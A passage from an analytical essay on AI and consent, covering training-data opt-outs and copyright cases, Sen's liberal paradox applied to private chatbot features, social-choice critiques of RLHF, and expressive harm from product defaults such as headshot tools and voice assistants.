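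Fan and colleagues tested how honoring opt-outs affects a language model's performance. Removing sites that had excluded AI crawlers shrank their text collection by 8%. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the full collection and one on the reduced collection, each on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5% and the other averaged 42.8%.

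The compliant model's small lead comes from a single test, on which it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. On the other nine tests, the model trained on all the data is ahead by about 0.3 points. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, since Fan and colleagues trained only one model on each collection. On a separate set of factual questions, however, the compliant model was noticeably worse with facts from tables and lists, and with claims altered to mislead it.

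Fan and colleagues also simulated a much larger withdrawal, about as complete a boycott as news publishers could hope for. They removed 1,158 news publishers, which took out roughly another 4% of the text. The model's average score was 42.6%, and it did about as well without the publishers, even on questions about politics and recent events. Fan and colleagues think it picked up the same facts from other sites and republished articles. The opt-outs therefore hurt the developer little, partly because they failed to keep the material out.

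Medical text was harder to replace. In another experiment, researchers took a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without text from medical sites that had opted out. With that text, its score rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions from biomedical research and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a test of public health and science. The same comparison at a smaller scale showed no consistent gain, so the gains may depend on how much training the model has had.

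Marta can't conclude that large companies would lose equally little, because a model of this size is tiny by current standards. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, both versions scored 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A stronger model might benefit more from the missing articles. Fan and colleagues leave open whether it would, and what will happen if many more sites opt out.

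### Learning a style from a few pictures

Image models provide a more direct test of whether keeping art out of training protects artists. For *Opt-In Art* (2024), Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues trained a model from scratch on 9.11 million photographs, after removing pictures that seemed to contain art. They checked 10,000 of these photographs by hand and found no paintings, though about 70 contained other artistic objects, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. A sample of that size can't rule out some 2,700 paintings in the full collection, but Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model they used for comparison, was probably trained on more than 191 million images containing art.

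They next chose 17 artists with distinct styles and, for each one, trained a small set of extra model parameters on 9 to 50 of the artist's paintings, about 22 on average. They then showed 42 participants three works by an artist and asked which of two generated pictures matched the style better, collecting 2,242 answers.

Participants preferred the photograph-trained model to Stable Diffusion 76.2% of the time when Stable Diffusion was given only the artist's name. This comparison somewhat favors the photograph-trained model, which had just been trained on the artist's paintings. When Stable Diffusion used StyleAligned, a method for copying the style of a reference picture, participants chose the photograph-trained model only 31.5% of the time. Earlier exposure to art therefore still helps, but the photograph-trained model learned recognizable styles without it and produced competitive results.

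The experiment used artists whose styles are easy to recognize, such as Picasso, Matisse and Lichtenstein, so it doesn't show how well the method works for a less distinctive illustrator. But even if Marta and every other illustrator opted out, and every company complied, a customer with about twenty of her pictures might still be able to teach a model her style at home. Her opt-out would not stop him because it applies only to training by companies.

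Ren and colleagues also see an opportunity here, since artists could choose to contribute a few works to a model trained on no other art. *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (2023), an earlier proof of concept, expressed the hope that artists would worry less about imitation if models relied less on their work. That would solve only the problem of consent, because a picture in a newly invented style can still take a commission from Marta.

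Copyright generally protects particular works and not styles, so Marta may have no claim against the customer who imitates her. The House of Lords committee recommended new protection against harmful "in the style of" outputs (Mann, 2026, *UK Lords warn of AI impact on creative industries*). A subject-level block on using Marta's name to request imitations would protect her better than a training opt-out, although users could still describe her style without naming her.

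### Market dilution

Under American law, copyright owners can't stop a "fair use" of their work, and judges can look at all the works together when they decide what is fair. They consider four factors, the fourth of which is the effect on the market for the work. If training on Marta's drawings is fair use, American copyright law doesn't require a company to respect her opt-out.

Courts have usually looked for outputs that copy a work or replace a license for it. In the third part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US Copyright Office argued that the fourth factor should also cover market dilution. A model trained on romance novels might produce thousands of new ones without copying any particular book. Human authors would then sell fewer books, and readers would have more trouble finding those books. The Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory" but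 pointed out that the statute refers to effects on the market without limiting them to those caused by copying.

Judge Vince Chhabria took a similar view in *Kadrey v. Meta* in June 2025. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. He ruled for Meta because the authors had presented no meaningful evidence of market dilution, but he thought authors with better evidence would often win. He wrote that large numbers of AI-generated novels might not hurt a famous author much but could keep the next Agatha Christie from finding readers.

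This argument avoids the problem that Marta is only one illustrator in a million. Under the fourth factor, judges ask what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, so the relevant loss in the example is the full $5,000, not Marta's half cent. If a court found that training was not fair use, the company would need permission for the works it used, which goes well beyond an individual opt-out.

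Judge William Alsup rejected the idea in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, two days before Chhabria's decision. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing books, and said copyright doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria replied that a teacher can't enable one person to produce countless competing works in almost no time. The difference in scale is real, but it doesn't fully answer Alsup, because there still needs to be a reason for copyright law to restrict books that copy nobody's expression, however many there are.

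The experiments described above also make causation harder to prove. Authors have to show that the use of their books caused the dilution, but a company could respond that a model trained only on permitted material would have flooded the market anyway. Fan and colleagues' results somewhat support that response, at least for small language models and general knowledge. But they didn't test fiction, and a model might need many novels to write a readable one. Neither trial-court decision binds other judges, who can still choose between the two.

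### Acting together

Creators can also try to protect themselves as a group. The available methods differ in whether they bind people who never joined:

| Method | Whom it binds | What happens to a creator who stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated withholding | Only those who join | Companies can still use her work, which weakens the boycott |
| Voluntary collective license | Members and the companies that sign | She keeps her rights and gets no payment |
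| Extended collective license | Everyone in the category who hasn't opted out | The license covers her work unless she objects |
| Opt-in rule | Every developer within reach of the law | Developers need her permission even if she does nothing |
| Class settlement | Every class member who hasn't excluded herself | She can still sue, but the others settle |

Withholding data works only if the participants have something a company can't get elsewhere. Fan and colleagues' simulated news boycott had little effect, but the medical publishers they studied might have some bargaining power. News publishers may do better by withholding today's reporting from chatbots that look up answers, since a model can't have learned this morning's news in training. Szpunar's opinion would help them because, according to the publishers' council, he thinks they should be able to block such uses without disappearing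 from search results.

Under a collective license, an organization grants permission for many works at once and divides the fees. This saves Marta from negotiating with every AI company, but she gets paid for a use she may have wanted to prevent. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee has called for voluntary schemes, according to Mondaq's *EU Committee On Legal Affairs Issues Report On Generative AI And Copyright*. An extended license also covers creators who never joined the organization. Spain's culture ministry drafted one for AI training in 2024, which would have added another opt-out for creators who didn't want a license. The ministry withdrew the draft after creators protested.

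An opt-in rule makes the company responsible for getting permission. Marta would no longer need to know about robots.txt, and a publisher's copy of her drawing would be as protected as her own. But a national rule may not apply to a model that a company trains abroad, which is one of the issues in the Getty appeal. The rule also doesn't stop competition from models trained on the work of willing contributors. If only 1% of the million illustrators agreed, each would still lose $3,155 in the example with diminishing returns.

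The best-known class settlement came in *Bartz*, where Alsup had found that training on books could be fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 before legal fees for each of about 480,000 books. The settlement covered only books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries and whose owners had registered them with the Copyright Office in time, so most authors whose books were used to train AI models got nothing from it.

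Members of the class could opt out and keep the right to sue. Those who didn't gave up their past claims over the downloaded books and had to file a claim to be paid. The journalist John Carreyrou and five other writers sued Anthropic and five other AI companies in December 2025. They objected that the settlement paid about 2% of the maximum damages for deliberate infringement, which are $150,000 per work.

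None of these individual decisions could stop the settlement for everyone else. The settlement also didn't stop the behavior that many authors objected to. Anthropic had to pay authors a large sum for how it had obtained their work and destroy the pirated files, but it didn't have to retrain its models or stop training on books it had bought. The authors also got no protection from what its models write.

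### What opt-outs cost other people

Developers argue that opt-outs are already too expensive. De Champris warns that competing protocols would fragment the web and raise the cost of complying with the law. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords urges UK government to protect IP against AI misuse* reports that Google and Meta told the Lords committee a fixed technical standard could become outdated while better tools were still emerging. But the lack of a standard also hurts creators, because if every company may choose which signals to obey, Marta has to send all of them.

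In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief, Biga (2026) defends the EU's opt-out as a compromise. He argues that requiring developers to license every item would prevent some countries from developing models that handle their own language and culture well. He adds that creators keep their copyright in any model output that copies their work. That is true, but it doesn't help Marta with pictures that compete with hers without copying them.

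Researchers also worry that the sites that opt out are not a random sample. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined C4, a widely used collection of web text. Within about a year, new robots.txt restrictions had closed off 5% of the whole collection but 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. They warned that this would make training data less varied and less up to date, and hinder academic and nonprofit researchers, who can't afford the licenses that large companies can buy. In Fan and colleagues' collection, obeying the opt-outs reduced the share of news and science and increased the share of personal blogs, although the overall mix changed little.

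Opting out can therefore affect other people too. A nurse who asks a chatbot about a drug may get a slightly worse answer because a medical publisher has withheld its articles. The gains of 1.6 and 2.4 points in the medical experiment suggest that this effect is modest so far, and a developer could avoid it by paying the publisher for a license. When an individual illustrator withdraws her work, the model's users lose practically nothing, for the same reason that her withdrawal doesn't protect her income.

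## Should objections to other people's private AI use count?

Marta loses commissions because other people use image models, whether or not she approves of the models. But people also object to AI behavior that doesn't affect them. A nosy preference is a preference about what other people do in their private lives, such as a wish that strangers wouldn't treat a chatbot as a lover. A company that tries to please its users must decide whether to count such preferences. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that counting all of them can conflict with even a little personal freedom.

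### Sen's theorem

Sen (1970) begins *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* with a common complaint about majority rule. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer them white, and a "nosey" majority shouldn't decide whether you sleep on your back or your belly. Sen stated an extremely weak form of this idea and asked whether any social choice rule could satisfy it along with two other conditions.

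The condition of unrestricted preferences requires the rule to produce a choice however people rank the options. The Pareto condition forbids society to choose an option if everyone prefers another available option. Minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each control the choice between at least one pair of options. If one of these people prefers one option in her pair, society must not choose the other while the one she prefers is available.

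No rule can satisfy all three. To prove this, Sen needed only one set of preferences that defeats every rule, and he found it in a story about a prude, a lewd man and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. There are three options:

- x: the prude reads the book.
- y: the lewd man reads it.
- z: nobody reads it.

The prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it, so he ranks the options z, x, y. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it and thinks it a waste if nobody does, so he ranks them x, y, z.

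Options x and z differ only in whether the prude reads the book. That is his own business, and he prefers z, so z ranks above x. Options y and z differ only in whether the lewd man reads it, and he prefers y, so y ranks above z. Both men prefer x to y, so by the Pareto condition x ranks above y. The ranking is therefore circular, with y above z, z above x, and x above y, so any option society chooses violates one of the conditions.

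The result holds even if the two rights have no option in common. Suppose one person has the last word on a and b and ranks the options d, a, b, c, while another has the last word on c and d and ranks them b, c, d, a. Their rights put a above b and c above d. Both people prefer b to c and d to a, so the ranking again forms a cycle, with a above b, b above c, c above d, and d above a. If two people both have the last word on the same pair, their rights conflict whenever they disagree about it.

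### Two users and a companion mode

Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, point out that this case is unusual because there is only one copy of the book. Somebody has to allocate it, so the two men can't both do as they like. Software is different, because everyone can use it at once.

Suppose a chat assistant has a romantic-companion mode that each user can turn on or off. OpenAI planned a similar feature, an adult mode for ChatGPT, and then shelved it. Ruth finds the mode degrading. She values keeping her own mode off at 1 and having Leo's off at 2. Leo enjoys the mode and thinks Ruth needs it more than he does. He values having his own mode on at 1 and having hers on at 2.

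| Who uses the mode | Value to Ruth | Value to Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 0 |
| Only Ruth | 2 | 2 |
| Only Leo | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 3 |

If Ruth and Leo each control only their own setting, Ruth turns hers off and Leo turns his on, whatever the other does. Each gets 1, although both would prefer that only Ruth used the mode, which would give them 2 each. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the one facing the users of the photo-editing assistant.

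A person's preference between two outcomes is nosy if the outcomes differ only in the other person's setting. Ruth's preference for "neither" over "only Leo" is nosy because only Leo's setting differs. Leo's preference for "only Ruth" over "neither" is nosy because only Ruth's setting differs. Ruth's preference for "neither" over "only Ruth" concerns her own setting, so it isn't nosy. Removing the nosy preferences removes the 2s and makes "only Leo" the best outcome for both.

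The conflict also depends on how strong these preferences are. If each valued the other's setting at 0.5 instead of 2, "only Leo" would still be worth 1 to each, while "only Ruth" would be worth 0.5, so neither would want to swap. For the conflict to arise, both people also have to be nosy. If Leo didn't care what Ruth did, "only Ruth" would be worth nothing to him and he would reject it, so they would no longer be unanimous.

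Sen's conflict therefore doesn't arise when one person disapproves and the user just wants to be left alone, which is presumably the usual situation. Ruth can't claim that everyone would prefer a different outcome, so she needs some other reason why her objection should override Leo's choice. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996), an economic analysis, reaches the compatible conclusion that such paradoxes will be unlikely and will involve only small welfare losses if a constitution's writers choose the right actions to protect.

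### Could Ruth and Leo trade their rights?

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people can waive their rights. If the prude insists on not reading the book, the lewd man will exercise his own right and read it, which is the outcome the prude likes least. The prude does better to give up his right, so under Gibbard's rule, his preference for nobody reading the book (z) over reading it himself (x) does not count. The remaining preferences rank x first, the lewd man reading it (y) second, and z third, without a cycle, so the prude reads the book. Karni (1976) notes in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* that rights that can be waived in this way are consistent with unrestricted preferences and the Pareto condition.

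Ruth and Leo could make a similar deal in which she turns her mode on, he turns his off, and each gets 2 instead of 1. But each could then get 3 by secretly switching back. To enforce the deal, the company would have to tell each of them what the other was doing in private, so they would lose some of the privacy that made these choices their own. The deal is also rather strange, because Ruth would flirt with a chatbot just to stop Leo from doing so.

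Another weakness of Gibbard's rule is that it infers the waiver from a person's ranking. Ruth might prefer the trade and still think it beneath her to bargain over someone else's private life. If she and Leo agree to it, the company has no reason to object, but it can't assume that users have made such deals just because their preferences would make the deals attractive.

### Rights as limits on the options

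Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people exercise their rights by fixing certain features of the world, not by ranking outcomes for society. Society then chooses among the options that remain. Ruth fixes her setting at off and Leo fixes his at on. Society can still decide how the company should check users' ages, but it never has to compare "only Ruth" with "only Leo", so no circle can arise.

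Nozick accepts that people may end up with one outcome when they would all prefer another. That seems reasonable if it keeps others out of one's private choices. But we can't tell from his account which choices are private. If a company never builds a companion mode, Leo has no setting to choose, and we would need a further argument to show that the company owes him that mode.

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992), in *Individual Rights Revisited*, develop a similar idea using a "game form", which lists the actions open to each person and the outcomes those actions jointly produce. On this account, Leo has a right to choose his setting if he may turn the mode on or off and nobody may stop him. *Individual Rights Revisited* illustrates the difference from Sen's definition with two men who each own a white shirt and a blue one. The first man wants their shirts to match, and the second wants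 them to differ. Neither knows what the other wants, so each guards against his worst outcome, and both put on white. The second man would now rather be wearing blue, so under Sen's definition society has failed to respect his right, even though he chose his own shirt freely.

If both men have the last word on their own shirts in Sen's sense, society has to reject all four combinations, because each one leaves one of the men wishing he had worn his other shirt. Yet the two men can each choose a shirt without violating anybody's rights.

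According to Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, Gibbard had dealt with this kind of case by protecting a preference only if the person holds it unconditionally. The first man wants to wear white only if the second does, so Gibbard's milder right wouldn't protect that preference. It would still protect Ruth's and Leo's preferences about their own settings, since each would choose the same way whatever the other did.

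The game form suits software well, since a settings menu is nearly a list of permitted actions. But Pattanaik and Xu show that such a list can't express some rules without referring to motives. For example, an employer may fire a worker for many reasons, but not because of her religion. Similarly, Leo's right means little if the company must leave the mode available but may close his account to punish him for using it.

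The new definition doesn't eliminate Sen's conflict, however. When Ruth and Leo choose freely, they still end up with 1 each, though both would prefer the outcome worth 2. Gaertner and his coauthors describe more accurately what a right is, but anyone who accepts their account has to put rights ahead of unanimous preferences in a case like this.

### Leaving nosy preferences out

Nosy preferences do more damage when a company adds up gains and losses. Suppose Leo is the only one of 1,000 users who uses the companion mode. He gains 10 from it, and each of the others loses 0.02 from knowing that he has it. Their losses total 999 × 0.02 = 19.98, which is more than Leo's gain, so the external-effect formula would favor a ban even though few of them would complain about so small a loss.

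The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that such a calculation should exclude "external" preferences, which concern the goods and opportunities other people have. He thought that including them was a form of double counting, since Leo's critics would have a say over their own lives and then a further say over his. If the company leaves out their disapproval, the total is 10 and the mode stays. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion for antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy or malice. That would exclude the objection of a user who wanted to ban the mode to spite lonely people, but probably not that of Ruth, who sincerely thinks the mode is degrading.

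Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences also covers generous ones, which one might want to count. A sighted user who asks the company to support screen readers has such a preference, but the company can safely leave it out of the total because blind users' own preferences already count. Mixed motives are harder to handle. A mother may want the mode banned for teenagers partly because she disapproves of what other families allow and partly because her son will feel left out if others have it and he doesn't. Dworkin recognized that personal and external preferences can be too closely tied together for a vote to separate them.

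Neither exclusion would rule out Paula's complaint about altered photographs. She wants to restrict what other people do, but her reason is that the pictures are of her.

Sen himself responded by weakening the Pareto condition. In work from 1976 that Suzumura reconstructs, Sen distinguishes what a person prefers from which of her preferences she wants society to count. A "liberal", in this sense, wants society to count only those of her preferences that are compatible with other people's wishes about their own protected choices. In the book example, the two protected preferences together give the order y, z, x. If the prude is a liberal, he still prefers x to y, but he doesn't ask society to count that preference. The rule then no longer treats the preference for x over y as unanimous, so society chooses y, in which the lewd man reads the book and the prude doesn't have to.

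One such person is enough, as long as the rights themselves don't conflict as they did with the shirts. That person could be either Leo or Ruth, but if neither is willing, the circle returns. In a later paper, *Rights*, Sen (1996) adds that the paradox can affect how we interpret "preference" and "unanimity". Two people may give the same ranking without wanting anyone to impose it.

This seems the most useful of the replies for a company, because the company can ask users separately whether they dislike a behavior and whether they want their dislike to limit what other people may do. For those who answer yes to the second question, the company still needs a principle like Dworkin's, or a reason why the behavior isn't private.

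People may also disagree about what the behavior is. Ruth may see Leo's chats as degradation, while he sees them as practice for dating. According to the science site Mapping Ignorance, some hoped that allowing for such differences would weaken the paradox. The philosopher Hun Chung proved that rights can conflict with the Pareto condition even then.

### Does the theorem rule out an AI system that suits everyone?

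In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers. Mishra concludes that if the process is democratic, it can't protect the private ethical preferences of more than one rater. He adds that any model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

His example has two raters and three possible outputs about a political party:

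| | Output | Rater A's rank | Rater B's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The party is fascist | 2nd | 3rd |
| 2 | The party is not fascist | 3rd | 1st |
| 3 | The matter is complicated | 1st | 2nd |

Mishra argues that respecting the raters' rights puts output 3 above output 1 and output 2 above output 3, and that this leads to an inconsistency. But it doesn't with these rankings, because A and B agree only that output 3 is better than output 1, and the order 2, 3, 1 satisfies that as well as both rights. To produce an inconsistency, B would have to rank the outputs 1, 2, 3. He would then rather have the model call the party fascist than deny it, although Mishra says he feels strongly that it isn't fascist.

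The theorem is still valid, but it doesn't fit this kind of case well, because Sen's rights cover options that differ only in one person's private affairs. When a model gives the whole world the same answer about a party, that answer isn't anyone's private affair, and neither rater has a good claim to decide it alone.

Personalization makes part of the outcome private. Each option is now a pair of outputs, one for each person, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 options. The system can give A output 3 and B output 2. If neither cares what the other reads, both get their first choice, so no other pair would be better for either of them, and nobody's right is violated. The impossibility returns only if they care enough about what the other reads. For example, A might put up with reading output 2 himself as long as B didn't read it, and B might feel the same way about A and output 3.

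Mishra's inference holds for some combinations of preferences, but not for everyone's private preferences in general. The theorem shows that every rule fails for at least one possible set of rankings. It doesn't show that a model must fail every actual user, or that people's actual preferences about other users' chats are strong enough to cause such a failure.

His practical advice already points toward personalization, since he recommends a family of models for particular groups or tasks instead of one model for everyone. He also mentions a student who would rather not encounter language she considers racist. A personal setting is enough if she only minds reading it, but not if her classmates pick it up from the assistant and repeat it to her.

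A later paper, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), also treats choosing one model for many people as a social choice problem. It proves that it is one when a weighted sum of features represents each person's preferences, much as in Freedman's method. It lists personalization among the alternatives for people whose preferences differ.

### Distaste, moral belief and predicted harm

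Ruth may have several reasons for saying that people shouldn't have AI lovers:

| What Ruth thinks | Kind of objection | What could change her mind |
|---|---|---|
| The idea makes her skin crawl | Distaste | Getting used to it |
| It is wrong to imitate love | Moral belief | A moral argument |
| Men who use the mode will treat women worse | Predicted harm | Evidence about how users behave |

The book example contains the same ambiguity. In the philosopher G. A. Cohen's retelling, which Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes, the prude would rather read the book himself than let the lewd man read it because "less danger lies" that way. If he expects the lewd man to become a worse neighbor, his objection is more than squeamishness. He may be wrong, but other people can investigate his claim.

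A company can find out which objection matters most to Ruth by asking whether she would still want the ban if a good study found no harmful effect. If she would, her prediction of harm wasn't her main reason. That doesn't mean she was dishonest, since people often have several reasons and mention the one they expect others to accept.

Such a study could be inconclusive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company offers the mode to 10,000 randomly chosen men and withholds it from another 10,000. Over the next year, women report 120 men in the first group for harassment and 100 in the second, a difference of 0.2 percentage points. Even if the mode had no effect, random variation would produce a gap of 20 or more men in either direction in nearly one study in five. It would then be fair for Ruth to ask for a larger study and for Leo to object to losing the mode in the meantime.

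If a larger study confirmed the effect, Leo's use would no longer be purely private, and Ruth's objection would count in the same way as Paula's. The company still wouldn't have to ban the mode immediately. Almost 99% of the men who had access were never reported, so the company might first try to find out which features cause the trouble.

It is harder to decide whether moral beliefs should count, because they are often more serious than tastes and many good laws rest on them. But if sincere conviction were enough to stop what someone does in private, a majority could stop almost anything. Leo might be equally convinced that it is wrong for Ruth to ask the assistant to help her pray, so each of them has a reason to accept a rule that protects both.

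Some moral beliefs also include a claim about who can be hurt. If someone objects because she thinks the companion model itself can suffer, and she is right, then the act has a victim and isn't private. We can't yet tell from the evidence whether she is right, so her objection belongs with uncertain predictions of harm. The fear that Leo will become dependent on the mode is also a prediction, but of harm to the person who chose it. Someone who regards the mode as an insult to women is making a claim about women's standing, not just expressing distaste.

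Ruth can reasonably keep the mode off her own screen just because she dislikes it, but her dislike alone gives the company no reason to take it away from Leo.

### How many people want a rule for everyone

Research on social media offers some evidence of how often people want a rule for everyone when a personal setting is available. For *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?* (2023), Jhaver and Zhang surveyed 984 American adults, starting in November 2022. Participants rated their support for platform bans on hate speech, violent content and sexually explicit content, and for settings that let each user filter such posts. They then had to choose between the two.

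| | Hate speech | Violent content | Sexually explicit content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support platform bans | 72.8% | 73.1% | 66.2% |
| Support personal settings | 69.9% | 72.6% | 72.1% |
| Choose personal settings over platform-wide moderation | 52.4% | 52.0% | 55.3% |
| Perceived influence on other people (1 to 7) | 5.28 | 5.19 | 4.99 |
| Perceived influence on oneself (1 to 7) | 3.89 | 3.78 | 3.55 |

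Many participants supported both bans and personal settings. For hate speech, the first two percentages add up to 142.7, so at least 42% must have supported both. When participants had to choose, they divided almost evenly. The margin of error for this sample size is about 3 percentage points, so only the result for sexually explicit content is clearly above 50%. The personal setting also included "no moderation", so people who wanted no restrictions would have chosen it too.

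Between 45% and 48% preferred a rule for everyone, even though a setting could have kept the posts out of their own feeds. Hate speech and threats still harm their targets after other people filter them out. Sexually explicit content is closer to the companion mode, but posts are public, unlike Leo's chats. These figures therefore don't show that nearly half of Americans want to interfere in other people's private lives.

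Participants who thought the content had more influence on others were less likely to choose personal settings. For hate speech, each extra point on the seven-point scale multiplied the odds by 0.735, which would lower an even chance of choosing the setting to about 42%. For sexually explicit content, one more point would lower it only to about 46%. This suggests that many people who want bans expect harm, though a survey taken at one time can't establish causation. Strong supporters of free speech had about two to nearly three times the odds of choosing personal settings.

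These predictions are probably not very accurate. On average, participants rated the influence on others about 1.4 points higher than the influence on themselves. In a representative sample, the "other people" are similar to the people answering, so the two averages should be similar. Participants either overestimated the influence on others or underestimated the influence on themselves. Jhaver and Zhang favor the first explanation and call for research on the actual effects. They also suggest that platforms could rely more on personal settings for borderline content that people don't expect to affect others much.

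Other surveys suggest that the answer depends on the harm. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, 2,564 people judged posts that denied such things as the Holocaust or climate change, and were more willing to remove a post if its consequences were severe. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* reports that most people want platforms to restrict physical threats and defamation, which harm particular people. When the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave 2,000 Americans a more general choice, 60% preferred more user control, and 40% wanted companies to do more to reduce everyone's exposure to offensive content or misinformation.

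All of these surveys concern posts that other people can see. To measure nosy preferences about AI, researchers would have to ask about conversations that only the user will ever read. They could first ask whether a participant wants to ban the companion mode, and then whether she would still want to ban it if she knew that the mode didn't affect how its users treat other people.

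## Can a default do harm when every user can change it?

Most of the headshot tools in the Dawn writer's test replaced a woman's hijab with invented hair. Suppose one company responds by adding a checkbox, "Keep head coverings", and leaves it unticked by default. Samira, who wears a hijab, ticks the box in two seconds and gets an accurate picture, so by the external-effect formula she has lost almost nothing. She may still object that she has to ask to keep her own appearance when other customers don't. Her complaint is about what the company treats as normal, not what other people do with their own pictures, so it isn't a nosy preference.

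### Expressive harm

Expressive harm is harm done by what an act or policy expresses about a person's standing, apart from its material effects. Anderson and Pildes write in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000) that a person suffers it when others treat her according to principles that express negative or inappropriate attitudes toward her. In their example, neighbors casually toss beer bottles onto your lawn. If the wind had blown the bottles out of the neighbors' trash can instead, you would have the same mess to clean up, but nobody would have shown disregard for you.

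The same comparison works for the checkbox. Suppose 100 of the tool's 1,000 customers wear a hijab and want to keep it in their pictures, but only five of them find the box.

| Why the pictures come out as they do | Wrong pictures | Expressive harm |
|---|---|---|
| A bug unticks the box, and the company fixes it on finding out | 95 | Little or none |
| The company thinks uncovered hair looks more professional | 95 | Yes |
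| The company still thinks so, but a reminder gets all 100 women to tick the box | 0 | Yes |
| The company ticks the box for everyone | 0 | No |

The wrong pictures are the material effect of a default that few people change. A reminder can remove that effect but not the expressive harm, because the company still treats uncovered hair as the standard for a professional. Carelessness can be expressive too. If the bug survived because nobody had tried the tool on a woman in a hijab, Samira could fairly call that inconsiderate.

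Anderson and Pildes also describe a case with no material inequality. During a fuel shortage, a state could assign drivers days to fill up based on whether their license plates are odd or even, or based on race, with the same number of days for each race. Assigning days by race would leave nobody with less gasoline, but they think it would plainly be unconstitutional because the state would be using race far too casually.

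They don't think expressive and material harms can be measured on the same scale. On their view, a company therefore can't enter Samira's complaint into the formula as another hᵢⱼ and see whether other customers' convenience outweighs it. The company must first ask whether it is acting on respectful reasons, and only then weigh costs and benefits. This protects small groups from being outvoted, but it makes the theory demanding, so its conclusions depend heavily on how one decides what a default expresses.

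### Why Samira's own setting isn't enough

When Samira ticks the box, she changes only her own pictures. The next woman who wears a hijab finds the box unticked and has the same reason as Samira to think the company designed the tool for somebody else. Samira's choice is also private, so other customers don't learn that anyone objected.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has a more general explanation of why people can't secure this kind of respect on their own. His *Dignity and Defamation* (2009) defends laws against hate speech because they protect a public good, the assurance that members of a society give one another that each can live without fear, discrimination or violence. People get some of this assurance from what they see around them. A man who avoids a street covered in racist posters no longer has to look at them, but he still knows that his neighbors live with them and perhaps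 think nothing of it. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Waldron's later book, *The Harm in Hate Speech*, quotes his description of dignity as "one's status as a member of society in good standing". This status depends on other people, so nobody can secure it alone.

Waldron was writing about things like Nazi banners, which are very different from an unticked box. His argument explains why a personal setting can't restore assurance that people have lost, but it doesn't show that a particular default has damaged that assurance. One carelessly designed headshot tool probably does very little damage. If most such tools have the same default, Samira has better grounds for concluding that people don't expect to see a professional in a hijab.

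### Do people read defaults as recommendations?

Some experiments support the idea that people learn something about a company from its defaults. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006), by Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein, describes four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. When participants imagined setting the policy themselves, those who favored donation were more likely to make people donors by default. Participants who learned which default policymakers had chosen inferred what the policymakers thought people should do. The results for retirement saving were similar.

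People therefore reveal their attitudes when they choose a default, and others notice. Johnson and Goldstein also gave this as one reason defaults are powerful, along with the effort of changing them. But the experiments used imagined policies and tested only whether people infer what policymakers think they should do, such as donate their organs. They didn't test whether a default leads people to conclude that a company thinks less of people like them. To test that, researchers could show people the headshot tool with the box ticked, unticked or waiting for an answer, and ask whom they think the company made it for.

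Users draw conclusions from the default answers of language models. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. For 18 of the questions, participants thought nearly all the models leaned left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw this slant, though Republicans thought it was stronger. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, participants perceived less slant.

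A conservative can ask a chatbot for conservative arguments, but he may still feel that its makers regard his views as the ones that need a special request. The study doesn't establish that conservatives feel this way, because it measured how slanted the answers seemed to readers, and a reader can find an answer slanted without finding it disrespectful.

### Siri's voice

Voice assistants are the best-known example of a default criticized for what it expressed. By 2019, Apple's Siri had a female voice by default in 17 of its 21 languages, and Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana had only female voices. That May, UNESCO published a report named after Siri's answer to a sexist insult, "I'd blush if I could". The report argued that these assistants comply politely with people's curt orders, however rude. The more often people hear a woman's voice in this role, the more they may expect real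 women to behave the same way. According to the World Economic Forum's *Hey Siri, you're sexist, finds UN report on gendered technology* (2019), UNESCO called on companies to stop making assistants female by default, explore gender-neutral options and program assistants to discourage abuse.

Amazon and Apple had cited research showing that people prefer female voices. UNESCO replied in its report that the research was mixed. Some studies found that people prefer a male voice for authoritative statements and a female voice for help, while others found that people prefer the voice of the opposite sex. If customers like a woman's voice because they associate women with helping, their preference comes from the stereotype UNESCO was criticizing.

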